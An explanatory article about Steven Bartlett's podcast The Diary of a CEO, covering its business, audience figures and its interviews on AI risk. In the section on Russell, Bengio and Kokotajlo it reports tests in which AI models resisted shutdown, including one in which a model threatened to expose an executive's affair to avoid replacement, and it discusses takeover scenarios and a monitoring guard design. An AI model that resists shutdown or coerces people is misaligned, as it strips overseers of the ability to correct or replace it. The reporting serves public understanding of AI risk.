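# Steven Bartlett's The Diary of a CEO and the public debate on AI risk

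## Steven Bartlett, his podcast and its audience

*The Diary of a CEO* is an interview podcast that the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett has hosted since 2017. Episodes come out as audio and as video on YouTube, and commonly last one to two hours, sometimes longer. Guests have included actors, psychologists, doctors and heads of government. Since 2023 they have also included some of the best-known people who warn that artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to today's AI systems. In 2026, only *The Joe Rogan Experience* ranked higher among podcasts on Spotify worldwide. A conversation on Bartlett's show may well be the first long account of AI risk that a fair number of people have heard.

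Bartlett made his name in marketing. In 2014 he and Dominic McGregor founded Social Chain, a Manchester company that ran social media campaigns for brands. It merged with an online retailer, Lumaland, in 2019, and both founders left the following year. In 2021 Bartlett joined the panel of investors on *Dragons' Den*, a BBC programme in which entrepreneurs pitch their businesses. In 2023 he founded FlightStory, which combines a media production company with an investment fund. FlightStory produces the podcast and belongs to his holding company, Steven.com. When outside investors put an eight-figure sum into Steven.com in October 2025, Bartlett kept more than 90% of it, so he owns the show as well as presenting it.

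### From a diary to long interviews

At first, Bartlett used the podcast to read from his own diary at two in the morning and try to make sense of what he had written that week (Sataua, 2026, *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone*). The first episode, released on 29 September 2017, was about what it takes to be an entrepreneur. About 40 people listened to the early recordings, many of them his friends, according to a FlightStory press release on Podnews, *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026). The first guest, Mark Stringer, the head of a design agency, appeared in the sixth episode. Bartlett found other people's lives more interesting than his own, and interviews became the main format.

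The show kept no regular schedule until 2020, when Bartlett began posting a full video episode on YouTube every week. Its subjects spread from business to psychology, health, relationships, science, technology and world affairs. Some health episodes drew criticism, including from a BBC investigation in 2024. Its political guests have included Kamala Harris, JD Vance and, on 22 October 2026, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. FlightStory counted 87 full-length video episodes in the first ten months of 2026, about two a week, which is twice the 2020 rate.

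AI is one subject among many on the show. Someone who subscribed for advice on sleep or starting a company will find an interview with Hinton in the same feed, whereas people who listen to a specialist AI podcast are already interested in AI.

### How the show earns and grows

In August 2021 Bartlett said that the podcast made $1.2 million a year. Sataua reports that he forecasts about $60 million for it in 2026, out of roughly $90 million for his whole media company. Both podcast figures are Bartlett's own, and they may not cover the same things. In 2021 he was talking mainly about sponsors, while the 2026 figure includes brand partnerships, products that his business owns and manufactures, subscriptions, memberships and events.

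Advertising still matters to the show, though Bartlett says he limits it. He told *Fortune* that he had refused a large payment from a company that wanted to take the show off YouTube and put 12 advertisements in it, with little say for him over which ones. He said that was "four times more ads than I have to put in now", which implies about three at present. The refusal cost him money in the short run but kept the show on the platform where it was growing fastest, so it is hard to separate principle from business sense, and Bartlett presents the decision as both. He also said that he had personally approached the founders of about 70% of the companies he works with.

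The Diary of a CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), an interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, came out on 27 November 2025 and runs for two hours and 23 minutes. It has two advertising breaks and three sponsors: ExpressVPN, the accounting software firm Intuit and Bon Charge. Two of the sponsors offer listeners a deal through a special link or code, which podcasts commonly use because it lets a sponsor trace a sale back to the show. The episode notes also link to Bartlett's own products: a book, a diary, a set of conversation cards and a membership called the DOAC circle.

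A request to share the episode widely, with a link, appears above all this, directly under the description of the guest. Listeners earn points for every referral, and the points unlock prizes. Harris's interview includes a call for public protest, so a listener persuaded by it has a civic reason to send it to friends. The points give the same listener a second reason, which would apply equally to an episode about diet, so the number of shares doesn't show why people shared the interview.

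Near the start of many episodes, Bartlett also asks viewers to subscribe to the channel. Subscribing is free and makes YouTube more likely to show them the next episode.

In August 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising regulator, ruled that the podcast had not made clear that a promotion for Huel, a maker of meal replacements, was an advertisement. Two years later it banned advertisements for Huel and the nutrition company Zoe that featured Bartlett, because they did not properly disclose his relationship with the two firms.

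Translation has also helped the show grow. It now appears in more than 20 languages, and FlightStory used AI voice technology to produce the translated versions of the Zelenskyy interview. The company says non-English audio tracks drew about 261 million YouTube views between January and October 2026, nearly a quarter of the total. Spanish tracks drew the most, followed by Russian, German, Portuguese and French.

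Bartlett wants to repeat the model with other people's shows. Steven.com already helps other creators build media brands and develop products, and he estimates its 2027 revenue at about $160 million. In September 2026 he announced OBSN, a creator platform, with a partner, Authentic. Cobb (2026) reports in *Creatorverse* that Bartlett hopes to invest $400 million in creators' businesses.

### How many people watch and listen

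No single figure measures the show's audience, because each platform counts something different. The table compares the show with Joe Rogan's, its usual rival.

| Measure | *The Diary of a CEO* | *The Joe Rogan Experience* |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify rank, worldwide, 2026 | 2nd | 1st |
| Spotify rank, United States, 2026 | 6th | 1st |
| Spotify rank, Britain, 2026 | 1st | 2nd |
| Weekly reach in Britain, July to September 2026 | 2nd | 1st |
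| YouTube subscribers, 1 November 2026 | 21.3 million | 21.2 million |
| YouTube subscribers, 13 November 2026 | 21.9 million | 21.2 million |

*Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026) lists the worldwide and American Spotify ranks, and *Comedy surges in Spotify Wrapped* (Bennett, 2026) lists the British one. Bartlett first overtook Rogan on Spotify in Britain a year earlier, as Podnews noted at the time.

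The British rows seem to contradict each other. Rogan leads in weekly reach in Podnews' *The Top 25 Podcasts in the UK for Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Edison Research's ranking of shows by how many weekly podcast listeners aged 15 and over they reach. *Spotify's Top 50 UK Podcasts* (Bowie, 2025) explains that the two rankings can differ because Edison surveys people about their listening on all platforms, including YouTube, while Spotify measures consumption only on Spotify. Spotify also seems to rank by minutes played, and Bowie wonders whether that favours long programmes. If so, that would lift Bartlett's show above short ones, but it would hardly explain his lead over Rogan on Spotify, since Rogan's episodes are also long. The safest reading is that the two shows are close in Britain and that Rogan is well ahead in the United States.

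The show's YouTube channel grew from about 14.2 million subscribers on 29 December 2025 to 21.3 million on 1 November 2026, a rise of roughly half in ten months. FlightStory announced that the show had become the most-subscribed podcast on YouTube's podcast charts, but it compared only shows in YouTube's Top 100 podcast chart. YouTube rounds its public subscriber counts to three significant figures, and the lead over Rogan was about the smallest difference those counts can show.

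The title soon changed hands. On 13 November the Indian entrepreneur Raj Shamani announced that his podcast, *Figuring Out*, had passed both of them with 22 million subscribers, according to Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026). Bartlett's channel had 22.3 million at the end of November, the latest count available, according to a *Daily Beast* figure cited in Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026). Shamani had 23 million by then.

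Views rose faster than subscribers. FlightStory reported 1.03 billion views between 1 January and 30 October 2026, up from 399 million in the first ten months of 2025. In the same release, it also gives 1.12 billion for a period only one day longer. FlightStory does not explain the difference of 87 million, which is far more than the channel's average of about 3.4 million views a day. Both figures support a claim of "more than a billion". At least the lower total includes Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, so watching a forty-second clip of a guest counts as much as watching the whole interview.

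Estimates per episode come closer to the audience for a full conversation. Podscribe, a company that measures podcast audiences, estimated an average of about 3.3 million downloads and views per episode in March 2026 and 4.4 million in July, the highest of any podcast in its rankings in both months. The Zelenskyy interview passed seven million views in ten days. These figures do not measure how many people stayed to the end, which matters because guests may spend two hours on an argument.

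### The interviews on AI

The table lists the principal interviews with people who warn about AI, with the longer titles cut.

| Guest | Date | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Mo Gawdat, former Google executive | June 2023 | *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | June 2025 | *Godfather of AI: I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!* |
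| Mo Gawdat | August 2025 | *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | September 2025 | *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030!* |
| Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology | November 2025 | *AI Expert: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!* |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist and textbook author | December 2025 | *6 People Are (Quietly) Deciding Humanity's Future!* |
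| Yoshua Bengio, pioneer of neural networks | December 2025 | *Creator of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!* |

Bartlett widened his range of guests in 2026. He interviewed critics of AI hype and discussed AI with John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist. On 11 June, Foley (2026) reported on that conversation in *5 highlights from John Lennox on 'Diary of a CEO'*.

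These guests use the term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies, so two guests who give different dates for its arrival may mean different things by the term.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, including scientific research and persuasion. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, since an AI that can do research could help design its successors.

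*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals line by line. A system may therefore learn something that only resembled the intended goal during training.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. This requires only that the system pursue some other aim and be able to prevent interference, not that it hate anyone.

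An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive but never again decide their own course. Mass unemployment, predicted in the title of Yampolskiy's episode, would not by itself meet this definition, however much misery it caused.

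## What the guests argued about the dangers of AI

Bartlett's guests mostly agree that superintelligence is possible and might come within a decade or two. They disagree about where the danger comes from and whether anyone can do much about it. Yampolskiy thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. Hinton, Russell, Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, think control may be possible but companies are not doing enough to achieve it. Harris, Gawdat and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, worry more about the people who build and use AI and the pressures on them. These positions overlap. Hinton, for example, blames competition and profit almost as much as Harris does.

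### The case that nobody can control a superintelligence

Yampolskiy told Bartlett in September 2025 that nobody can build a safe superintelligence. This is much stronger than saying that nobody knows how to build one yet, because it implies that more research will not help.

His reasoning, which he has also set out in a book, starts with the premise that people can't control a system without some idea of what it will do. Someone who could predict every move of an unbeatable chess program could play those moves and be as good as the program. In the same way, people could foresee all of a superintelligence's decisions only if they were as capable as it is. Asking it to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, because an explanation simple enough for a person to follow may leave out whatever matters.

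Safety would also have to last. With a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37% (0.99 to the 100th power). The total risk stays small only if the yearly risk keeps falling, even as the systems become more capable.

The chess example also suggests where the argument is weakest. A spectator can't predict the program's next move but can be very confident that it will win, because she knows its aim. People might likewise trust a superintelligence whose individual decisions they couldn't foresee if they knew its aims were good. So Yampolskiy's argument also depends on the claim that nobody will ever be able to establish such a system's aims reliably enough. Nobody can do so today, but that doesn't prove that nobody ever will.

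### Hinton on misuse and takeover

Hinton doesn't claim to know whether people can control AI. In The Diary of a CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he separated the risks of people misusing AI from the risk that AI becomes far smarter than people and decides it doesn't need them. He said misuse accounts for most of the dangers and all of the short-term ones. He talks mainly about the second risk because so many people doubt it is real.

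The episode notes for The Diary Of A CEO advertise six "deadly threats". These seem to be the six that Hinton discussed as misuse: cyberattacks, engineered viruses, election manipulation, online echo chambers, autonomous weapons and joblessness. But echo chambers and joblessness can result from companies seeking profit in the ordinary way, without anyone meaning harm, which is closer to Harris's argument.

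Hinton said cyberattacks rose about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because language models make it easier to trick people into giving away their passwords. He has spread his children's savings and his own across three Canadian banks in case an attack brings one of them down. He also fears that a small cult with a few million dollars, or one person with a grudge, a little molecular biology and a good knowledge of AI, could use AI to create a virus. A government might hold back for fear of retaliation or of the virus reaching its own people, but he argued that those fears would not stop a cult that wants to destroy the world.

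Bartlett asked whether autonomous weapons were dangerous because they might malfunction. Hinton said they would be dangerous even if they did exactly what their makers wanted. He argued that powerful countries would invade weaker ones more often, because losing robots would lead to far fewer protests at home than losing soldiers. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, or even on the machines being particularly clever.

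Hinton saw little point in guessing how a superintelligence might get rid of people, because it would have so many ways to do it. He argued that people have to make sure it never wants to. He compared today's AI to a tiger cub, which is safe to keep only if you can be sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. Bartlett pointed out that some pet lions are affectionate towards their owners. Hinton replied that we don't know whether we can make AI that won't want to hurt us.

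The only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He said it took a lot of evolution to develop that control, through hormones and the mother's inability to bear the sound of crying. So a more intelligent being need not want to dominate a less intelligent one, but the example gives engineers little idea of what to build.

Hinton came to these worries late, when he realised how much better digital systems are than brains at sharing what they learn. People pass on knowledge slowly, a sentence at a time, while identical copies of a neural network can exchange the changes in their connections directly. In The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat recalled seeing something similar at Google X, Google's experimental laboratory. A room of robotic arms kept failing to pick up children's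 toys. One Friday, he watched one arm lift a yellow ball, and by Monday morning every arm could do it.

### Russell, Bengio and Kokotajlo on making AI safe

Russell's *gorilla problem* illustrates why a superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Few people wish gorillas any harm, but people endanger them by clearing forests for farmland and timber. The comparison is one of the main themes of The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

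People design AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans, and Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, bases his research on that difference. He proposes machines that aim to do what people want but remain unsure what that is. Suppose an AI assistant is considering an action that would be worth +10 to its owner if it has understood her wishes and −20 if it has not, and it judges the two equally likely. If it goes ahead, the average result is −5. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it asks her first, she will allow the action if she wants it and stop it if she doesn't, so the average is +5.

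A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to accept her correction. It loses that reason if it becomes certain, and the reason weakens if she often makes mistakes. Today's training methods also do not reliably produce an AI that reasons this way.

Bengio pointed to tests in which AI models resisted shutdown. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar test in 2025. Researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's email, where it found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. People who worry about loss of control had long predicted something like this, because a system with almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches it off. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The result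 makes the worry much less speculative, though it can't be used to estimate how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Bengio proposes AI that is safe by construction, meaning that its safety comes from its basic design rather than from correcting bad behaviour afterwards. Through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025, he is working on a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Such a system could also guard other AIs by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. The guard would need to make good estimates about agents that may be as capable as it is. Companies would also have to want to use it, even though customers will pay a great deal for agents that complete tasks without interruption.

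Kokotajlo is gloomier about where AI is heading. He gave up $2 million rather than stay silent about OpenAI, according to The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's AI systems take over its research and soon produce superintelligence. In one ending, the company races on and its AI wipes people out. In the other, the company slows down in time and keeps control.

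Kokotajlo told Bartlett that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and put the chance of disaster at 70%. But he has also published a plan for avoiding it, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### Harris, Suleyman and Gawdat on people and incentives

Harris's argument begins with social media. When he worked on Gmail, an engineer casually suggested making people's phones buzz for every new email. Friends of his founded Instagram to let people share small moments of their lives, then ended up competing for attention. None of them set out to make anyone anxious or distracted. Harris concluded in The Diary of a CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025) that anyone who knows the incentives behind a technology can predict much about its effects.

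He then applied this to AI. An advance in rocketry doesn't help biologists, he said, but an advance in general intelligence would help every field that depends on thinking. The first company to reach AGI might therefore expect to own the world economy, and the first country might expect to win its wars. People who believe this will put up with job losses, security risks and higher energy prices, because these seem small next to living under a rival's AGI. This is the race dynamic, the pressure to build AI quickly because rivals will if you don't. Company leaders could be wrong about what AGI would bring them and still race to build it. Harris made a similar point when he said that what matters is what the people spending the trillions believe.

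Harris thinks the companies are really racing to automate AI research. At present, people at OpenAI read papers, think of improvements and run experiments to test them. If AI could do all this, a company could run a hundred million copies of its best researcher. That would explain why they care so much about programming, which is a large part of the job. Harris said in November 2025 that AI already wrote 70 to 90% of the code at the leading laboratories.

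That percentage overstates how much of the research AI was doing, since researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. A hundred million copies would also need vast computing power, both to run and to carry out their experiments. These limits could slow an explosion of AI research considerably, but they would not rule one out.

Suleyman came on the show in 2023, when he was running an AI company called Inflection. He talked about *containment*, the ability to limit a technology and, if necessary, stop it. Containment is hard because useful technologies get cheaper and spread, so it isn't enough for a few leading companies to behave well. It covers a risk that alignment leaves out, since a perfectly obedient AI would help Hinton's cult do the harm it intended.

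In his 2023 interview on The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat argued that nobody would stop AI because people can't trust each other to stop. He said Google would not pause if Meta might carry on in secret, and neither company could stop a 14-year-old writing code in a garage. He thought a war between machines and people was possible but wanted to deal first with harms that were three or four years away. He didn't say how it would end. He thought machines more intelligent than people might well bring about a utopia if they had our best interests in mind, but that nobody could know in advance whether they would.

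Some of what he told Bartlett that day does not hold up. He put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and suggested that a system with an IQ of 1,600 might be only months away. IQ tests rank people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure. He also said that AI was already sentient, but his argument about the danger doesn't depend on that claim.

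Gawdat had become more pessimistic by August 2025. In 2023 he had treated a bad outcome as one of two possibilities, but he now expected about 15 years of hell followed by heaven.

### How likely, how solvable, how stoppable

Hinton often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. He told Bartlett that this was "just gut". He picked a number between two positions he finds extreme. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks people will stay in control, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. No one has a record of similar events from which to calculate a better estimate.

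Kokotajlo's 70% is hard to compare with this because the figure is the chance of AI going "horribly wrong" in the title of his episode, but the chance of human extinction in the description. A future in which a few people used AI to rule everyone else for ever would fit the title but not the description.

Bengio considers even a 1% risk unacceptable, so for him the exact number hardly matters. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. By his reasoning, Hinton and Kokotajlo should support much the same precautions, even though their estimates are far apart.

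People could use Bengio's reasoning against almost any new technology, so long as somebody gave it a 1% chance of ending the world. Delay would also do harm, since Hinton expects AI to be magnificent in healthcare and some patients would die waiting for it. Bengio's argument therefore works only if there are good grounds for thinking the risk is at least 1%. The shutdown tests provide some grounds, as do the far higher estimates from several of the people who know the technology best.

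What people should do depends more on whether a technical solution exists. If Yampolskiy is right, the only safe course is not to build superintelligence, and safety research may even do harm by making people more willing to try. Hinton thinks the problem might be hopeless, but that it would be crazy to go extinct because nobody bothered to find out whether it is. His former student Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a company to build safe superintelligence. Hinton believes Sutskever has a method in mind, but Sutskever won't tell him what it is, and Hinton suspects many of the investors who have given the company billions don't know either. Hinton considers their faith reasonable given Sutskever's record, but a secret method is weak evidence that a solution exists.

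Hinton does not expect anyone to slow AI down. He said that China would not slow down even if the United States did. He also thinks AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons because it is useful in nearly every industry, while a bomb has only one use. Gawdat would agree. But Harris thinks public protest could change the incentives, and Kokotajlo's plan also assumes that people still have a choice.

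Hinton's remarks about viruses offer some support for the hopeful side. He thought governments might hold back from making them because a virus could spread to their own people. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be at least as dangerous to the country that built it. Racing makes sense only for those who expect to control what they build, so a government that shared Yampolskiy's view would have much less reason to race. If Yampolskiy is right about control and Gawdat is right that nobody will stop, people can only hope that an uncontrolled superintelligence turns out to be kind, as Gawdat thinks it might.

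### Forecasts about jobs

Hinton gave the clearest account of how AI might cause unemployment. His niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, and with a chatbot it takes five, so one person can now do the work of five. Whether the other four keep their jobs depends on demand. There are only so many complaints to answer, but people would probably want five times as much healthcare for the same price, so doctors could become far more productive without losing work. Hinton thinks most jobs are more like his niece's.

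He accepted that earlier technologies created new jobs. Bank tellers, for instance, moved on to more interesting work when cash machines arrived. But he said that if AI can do all routine intellectual work, it could also do most of the new jobs.

Other guests gave dates and numbers for their forecasts. The table also includes when they expect AGI and superintelligence, because the larger job losses they forecast depend on those technologies.

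| Guest | Forecast | When | Due by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gawdat, 2023 | AI transforms the world in unprecedented ways | 2025 or 2026 | Yes, but too vague to score |
| Gawdat | 30% of jobs lost | By 2027 | Not yet |
| Harris, 2025 | AGI, in the view of most people in the industry | In two to ten years | Not yet |
| Yampolskiy, 2025 | 99% unemployment | About 2030 | Not yet |
| Russell, 2025 | AGI could replace humans | By 2030 | Not yet |
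| Hinton, 2025 | Superintelligence | Probably in 10 to 20 years, perhaps sooner or much later | Not yet |

Gawdat's job forecast will be the first numerical one to come due. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, so a 30% loss there would mean about 48 million fewer people in work. Even in the worst year of the Great Depression, unemployment was about 25%. Nothing on this scale had happened by early December 2026. The forecast will almost certainly fail if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and it still looks very unlikely to come true if it means by the end of 2027.

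The early signs were much milder. Some months after Hinton's interview, Fortune reported that layoffs had not spiked, although evidence was growing that AI was reducing opportunities for recent graduates. In a survey by the New York Fed, firms that used AI were much more likely to retrain their workers than to dismiss them, but layoffs looked set to rise. This evidence is about a year old, which is a long time in AI. The evidence does fit Hinton's account of the letters, since an employer who needs fewer people can stop hiring without laying anyone off.

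Layoff figures and the official unemployment rate would both miss much of that. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who gives up or goes back to university. The share of all adults who have a job would be a better test of both forecasts, especially Yampolskiy's. If 99% of people had no work and no prospect of any, most would presumably stop looking, and the official rate could be far below 99%.

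For Yampolskiy's forecast to come true, employers would also have to buy the AI systems, reorganise their work around them and, for manual jobs, obtain an enormous number of robots. AI that could do nearly every job might therefore exist by 2030 while most people still had jobs.

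## How Bartlett questions his guests and what he thinks himself

Bartlett opened his June 2023 interview with Gawdat by warning that parts of it might leave people uncomfortable, upset or sad. He called it probably the most important episode he had ever recorded, and said he was publishing it anyway because he believed people had to start talking about where AI was heading if they wanted to avoid a bad future. The wording comes from The Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts of interviews and talks.

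Immediately afterward, before Gawdat had spoken, Bartlett asked viewers to subscribe. He said that 74% of the people watching the channel two months earlier had not subscribed, that the figure was now 69%, and that he wanted to get it down to 50%. He added that a bigger channel attracts bigger guests.

Bartlett then asked why the subject should matter to someone who had just clicked on the episode. Gawdat called it the most existential challenge humanity would ever face, bigger than climate change. Bartlett asked whether it was an emergency. Gawdat preferred the word "urgency", because he thought panicking would repeat the mistakes of the Covid pandemic.

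### Questions on the listener's behalf

Bartlett told Gawdat that he wanted people at every level to be able to follow, so he was going to "be an idiot". He interrupted Gawdat to ask what artificial intelligence is, what a singularity is and who Geoffrey Hinton is. He does the same with later guests. A specialist interviewer would probably skip these questions, and many of Bartlett's listeners would soon be lost.

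Bartlett's questioning works less well when he supplies the answer himself. When Gawdat said there was a sentience to the robotic arms at Google X, Bartlett told listeners that sentience means being alive. But grass is also alive, and sentience usually means the capacity to feel or to have experiences, which is much harder to establish in a machine. Gawdat went on to argue that AI would have more emotions than people do.

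Bartlett also asks guests about themselves. Midway through his November 2025 interview with Harris, he remarked that other guests described the situation matter-of-factly, while Harris seemed to feel it personally, and he asked where the passion came from. He told Harris that he looked a little traumatised. Harris, whose friends used to joke that he had "pre-traumatic stress disorder", said he had once assumed that there were adults in a room somewhere taking care of things. Then he met members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and found that he knew more than they did about what social media was doing to democracy.

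That answer explains why Harris gave up a career in technology companies to campaign, and it may well persuade a listener who was unmoved by the argument about incentives. But his sincerity is not evidence that he is right about AI.

### Would you press the button?

Bartlett has asked several guests whether they would press a button that stopped AI. Russell said "not yet", because he thought there was still a decent chance of making AI safe. Bengio would press it to stop the kinds of AI that might overpower people, and he gave his children as the reason. He saw no need to stop harmless kinds.

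Bartlett described to Yampolskiy a button that would permanently shut down every AI company. Yampolskiy asked exactly what it would do, and pointed out that hospitals, power plants and stock markets already depend on AI, so switching all of it off would kill people. Bartlett then made an exception for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and Yampolskiy agreed at once to stop the rest.

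So the three agree more than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Russell was answering a question about all progress in AI. Two months earlier he had signed a public statement, also signed by Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The button question is a good way to get a clear answer from a cautious academic, provided Bartlett says exactly what the button stops. But it leaves out the hardest part of a real halt, which is getting governments to agree on one and enforce it.

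### Why the builders carry on

Bartlett also asks why people who see the danger keep building AI. He put this to Harris more than once, first about the heads of AI companies in general and then about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He asked whether Harris thought Altman cared about humanity.

Harris thought that all of them did on some level. But each can tell himself that somebody worse will get there first if he doesn't. Earlier in the interview, Harris had compared AI with nuclear weapons. Leaders know that everyone loses a nuclear war, which gives rivals a reason to negotiate. The builder of a superintelligence might see three outcomes: he controls it and becomes something like an emperor, he loses control but it runs the world well, or it kills everyone and he is still the person who created humanity's successor. If the third outcome holds some appeal for him, fear will restrain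 him less than it restrained the nuclear powers.

Harris based this partly on a friend's account of conversations with senior people at the companies. According to the friend, they fall back on the idea that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, expect to die either way and find it thrilling to start the fire. Bartlett said the description gave him goosebumps and matched what he had heard himself. Some people in the industry may think like this, but companies would have a reason to race even if nobody did. A chief executive who dreads extinction and has no interest in digital gods would still face competitors.

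### What can people at home do?

Bartlett told Harris that he often asks guests what someone at home can do, but never arrives at a clear first step that everyone could take together. This admission is easy to miss because the transcript from The Singju Post (2025) swaps the two men's names in places. For example, it attributes to Harris a complaint that Altman won't come on "my podcast".

Harris first asked viewers to send the video to the ten most powerful people they knew and ask each of them to do the same. He also said people should vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top issue, support an agreement between the leading powers, and press for laws on safety testing, transparency and AI companions for children. He expected that people would end up protesting.

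Bartlett directly addressed only the last of these, by pointing viewers to the sharing links and prizes under the episode. Sharing a video is a clear first step, but it leaves the ten powerful people with the same question Bartlett started with, and most of them would need something more definite than concern before they could act.

### The objections he raises

Bartlett told Harris that he was trying to play devil's advocate as much as he could, though he had just agreed with him. In his December 2025 interview with Bengio, for example, he raised the objections that people had been frightened of new technologies before, that AI systems might be getting safer as they improved, and that a country that held back would fall behind.

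Past technology scares are a fair reason to be sceptical of any particular alarm. They can't settle whether this one is justified, because people have also ignored warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Bengio disagreed with the suggestion that systems were growing safer. He said that models had acted against their instructions more often in tests since they became better at reasoning, about a year earlier. The exchange is useful because the objection could be checked against data.

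The worry about falling behind comes up often. Bartlett asked Harris whether the companies had a point in saying that China would reach AGI first if America slowed down, and that Americans would then be China's "lapdog". Harris replied that people accept that nobody knows how to control the AI now being built, but then imagine that China would build a controllable one. He said China's leaders care most about staying in power, so they have no more use for an uncontrollable system than anyone else.

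Harris offered the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as proof that the world can cooperate. Bartlett countered with climate change. He remembered his father sitting him down to watch *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming, and said that decades of such warnings had not given China an economic reason to cut production far enough. Harris conceded that agreement gets harder the closer a technology is to the centre of the economy, and that AI would be the hardest case of all.

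This was probably Bartlett's best objection of the interview. Companies had to replace one set of chemicals with another under the ozone treaty, but a limit on AI would require AI companies to give up what they regard as the largest prize in history. Harris could only answer that countries might instead compete over useful, narrow AI in farming, manufacturing and education, and that China was already concentrating on such practical uses.

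Bartlett made another good point when, without denying the danger of autonomous weapons, he explained why the people who warn about it tend to lose the argument. A company that sells military drones can promise that fewer of its own country's soldiers will die, starting on the first day. The warning that automated responses might set each other off until two nuclear powers are at war sounds philosophical by comparison.

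Bartlett's challenges sometimes push a guest towards a stronger claim about AI. In 2023 Gawdat said that ChatGPT could not yet come up with anything really new. Bartlett disagreed, arguing that creativity is mostly combining familiar ideas. He had asked ChatGPT for a paradoxical truth that nobody had ever stated, and got the answer that you find what you are looking for as soon as you stop searching. He looked for the sentence online and couldn't find it. Although the idea is old and only the wording may have been new, Gawdat immediately agreed with him that creativity is algorithmic.

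### What Bartlett himself believes

Bartlett's opinions can be hard to separate from the positions he tries out on guests. When he told Harris that governments could simply tax the AI companies to pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, he was testing Harris's doubts about the idea, not proposing a policy. He did not endorse any particular law in that conversation. On some other matters he stated his own views plainly.

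Bartlett thinks incentives usually outweigh warnings. He has described the forces acting on AI as arrows of different lengths, with those for competition and profit much longer than the one for safety. He told Harris that lawmakers don't know what an Instagram story is, let alone a large language model. He also expected little progress in the United States over "the next couple of years" unless there was a massive political backlash, because President Trump was working so closely with the companies.

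Bartlett thinks public pressure is the one route that might work, because presidents and prime ministers want to keep their jobs and it would give them an incentive. In 2023 he had said only that people needed to start a conversation. By November 2025, after many more interviews, he had concluded that things would not turn around without "some kind of public push". He was also taking the risk more seriously than he once had. He recalled hearing Elon Musk's early warnings and wondering why anyone was discussing something a hundred years away.

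Bartlett is not very hopeful. He told Harris he was completely sure a better course was possible, but thought people would probably act only after a disaster, perhaps too late. He likes the saying that people change when the pain of staying the same exceeds the pain of changing. He also found it hard to imagine governments turning down AI surveillance, since there would be a good reason for each new camera or robot, such as fewer stabbings. He was encouraged by his audience's response, which astonished him because he hadn't been sure listeners would want a fairly technical subject.

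Bartlett has argued that job losses are already under way but hard to see, and he told Harris that huge losses seemed "largely inevitable". Part of his evidence was that he owned two electric cars that drive themselves, and he believed that driving was the biggest employer in the world. Farming employs far more people, but millions do drive for a living, so his general point still holds. He was also so struck by a Tesla shareholder meeting, where robots danced and Musk talked of ten billion more, that he sent it to his friends and everyone in his companies. Musk has often announced dates that Tesla then missed, so the presentation was better evidence of what he wants than of what will happen soon.

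### Private doubts and public optimism

Bartlett's most serious charge is that AI leaders say one thing in private and another in public. In June 2025 he told Hinton about a friend who knew the head of a leading AI company. According to the friend, this man privately expected a much bleaker future than he described in interviews.

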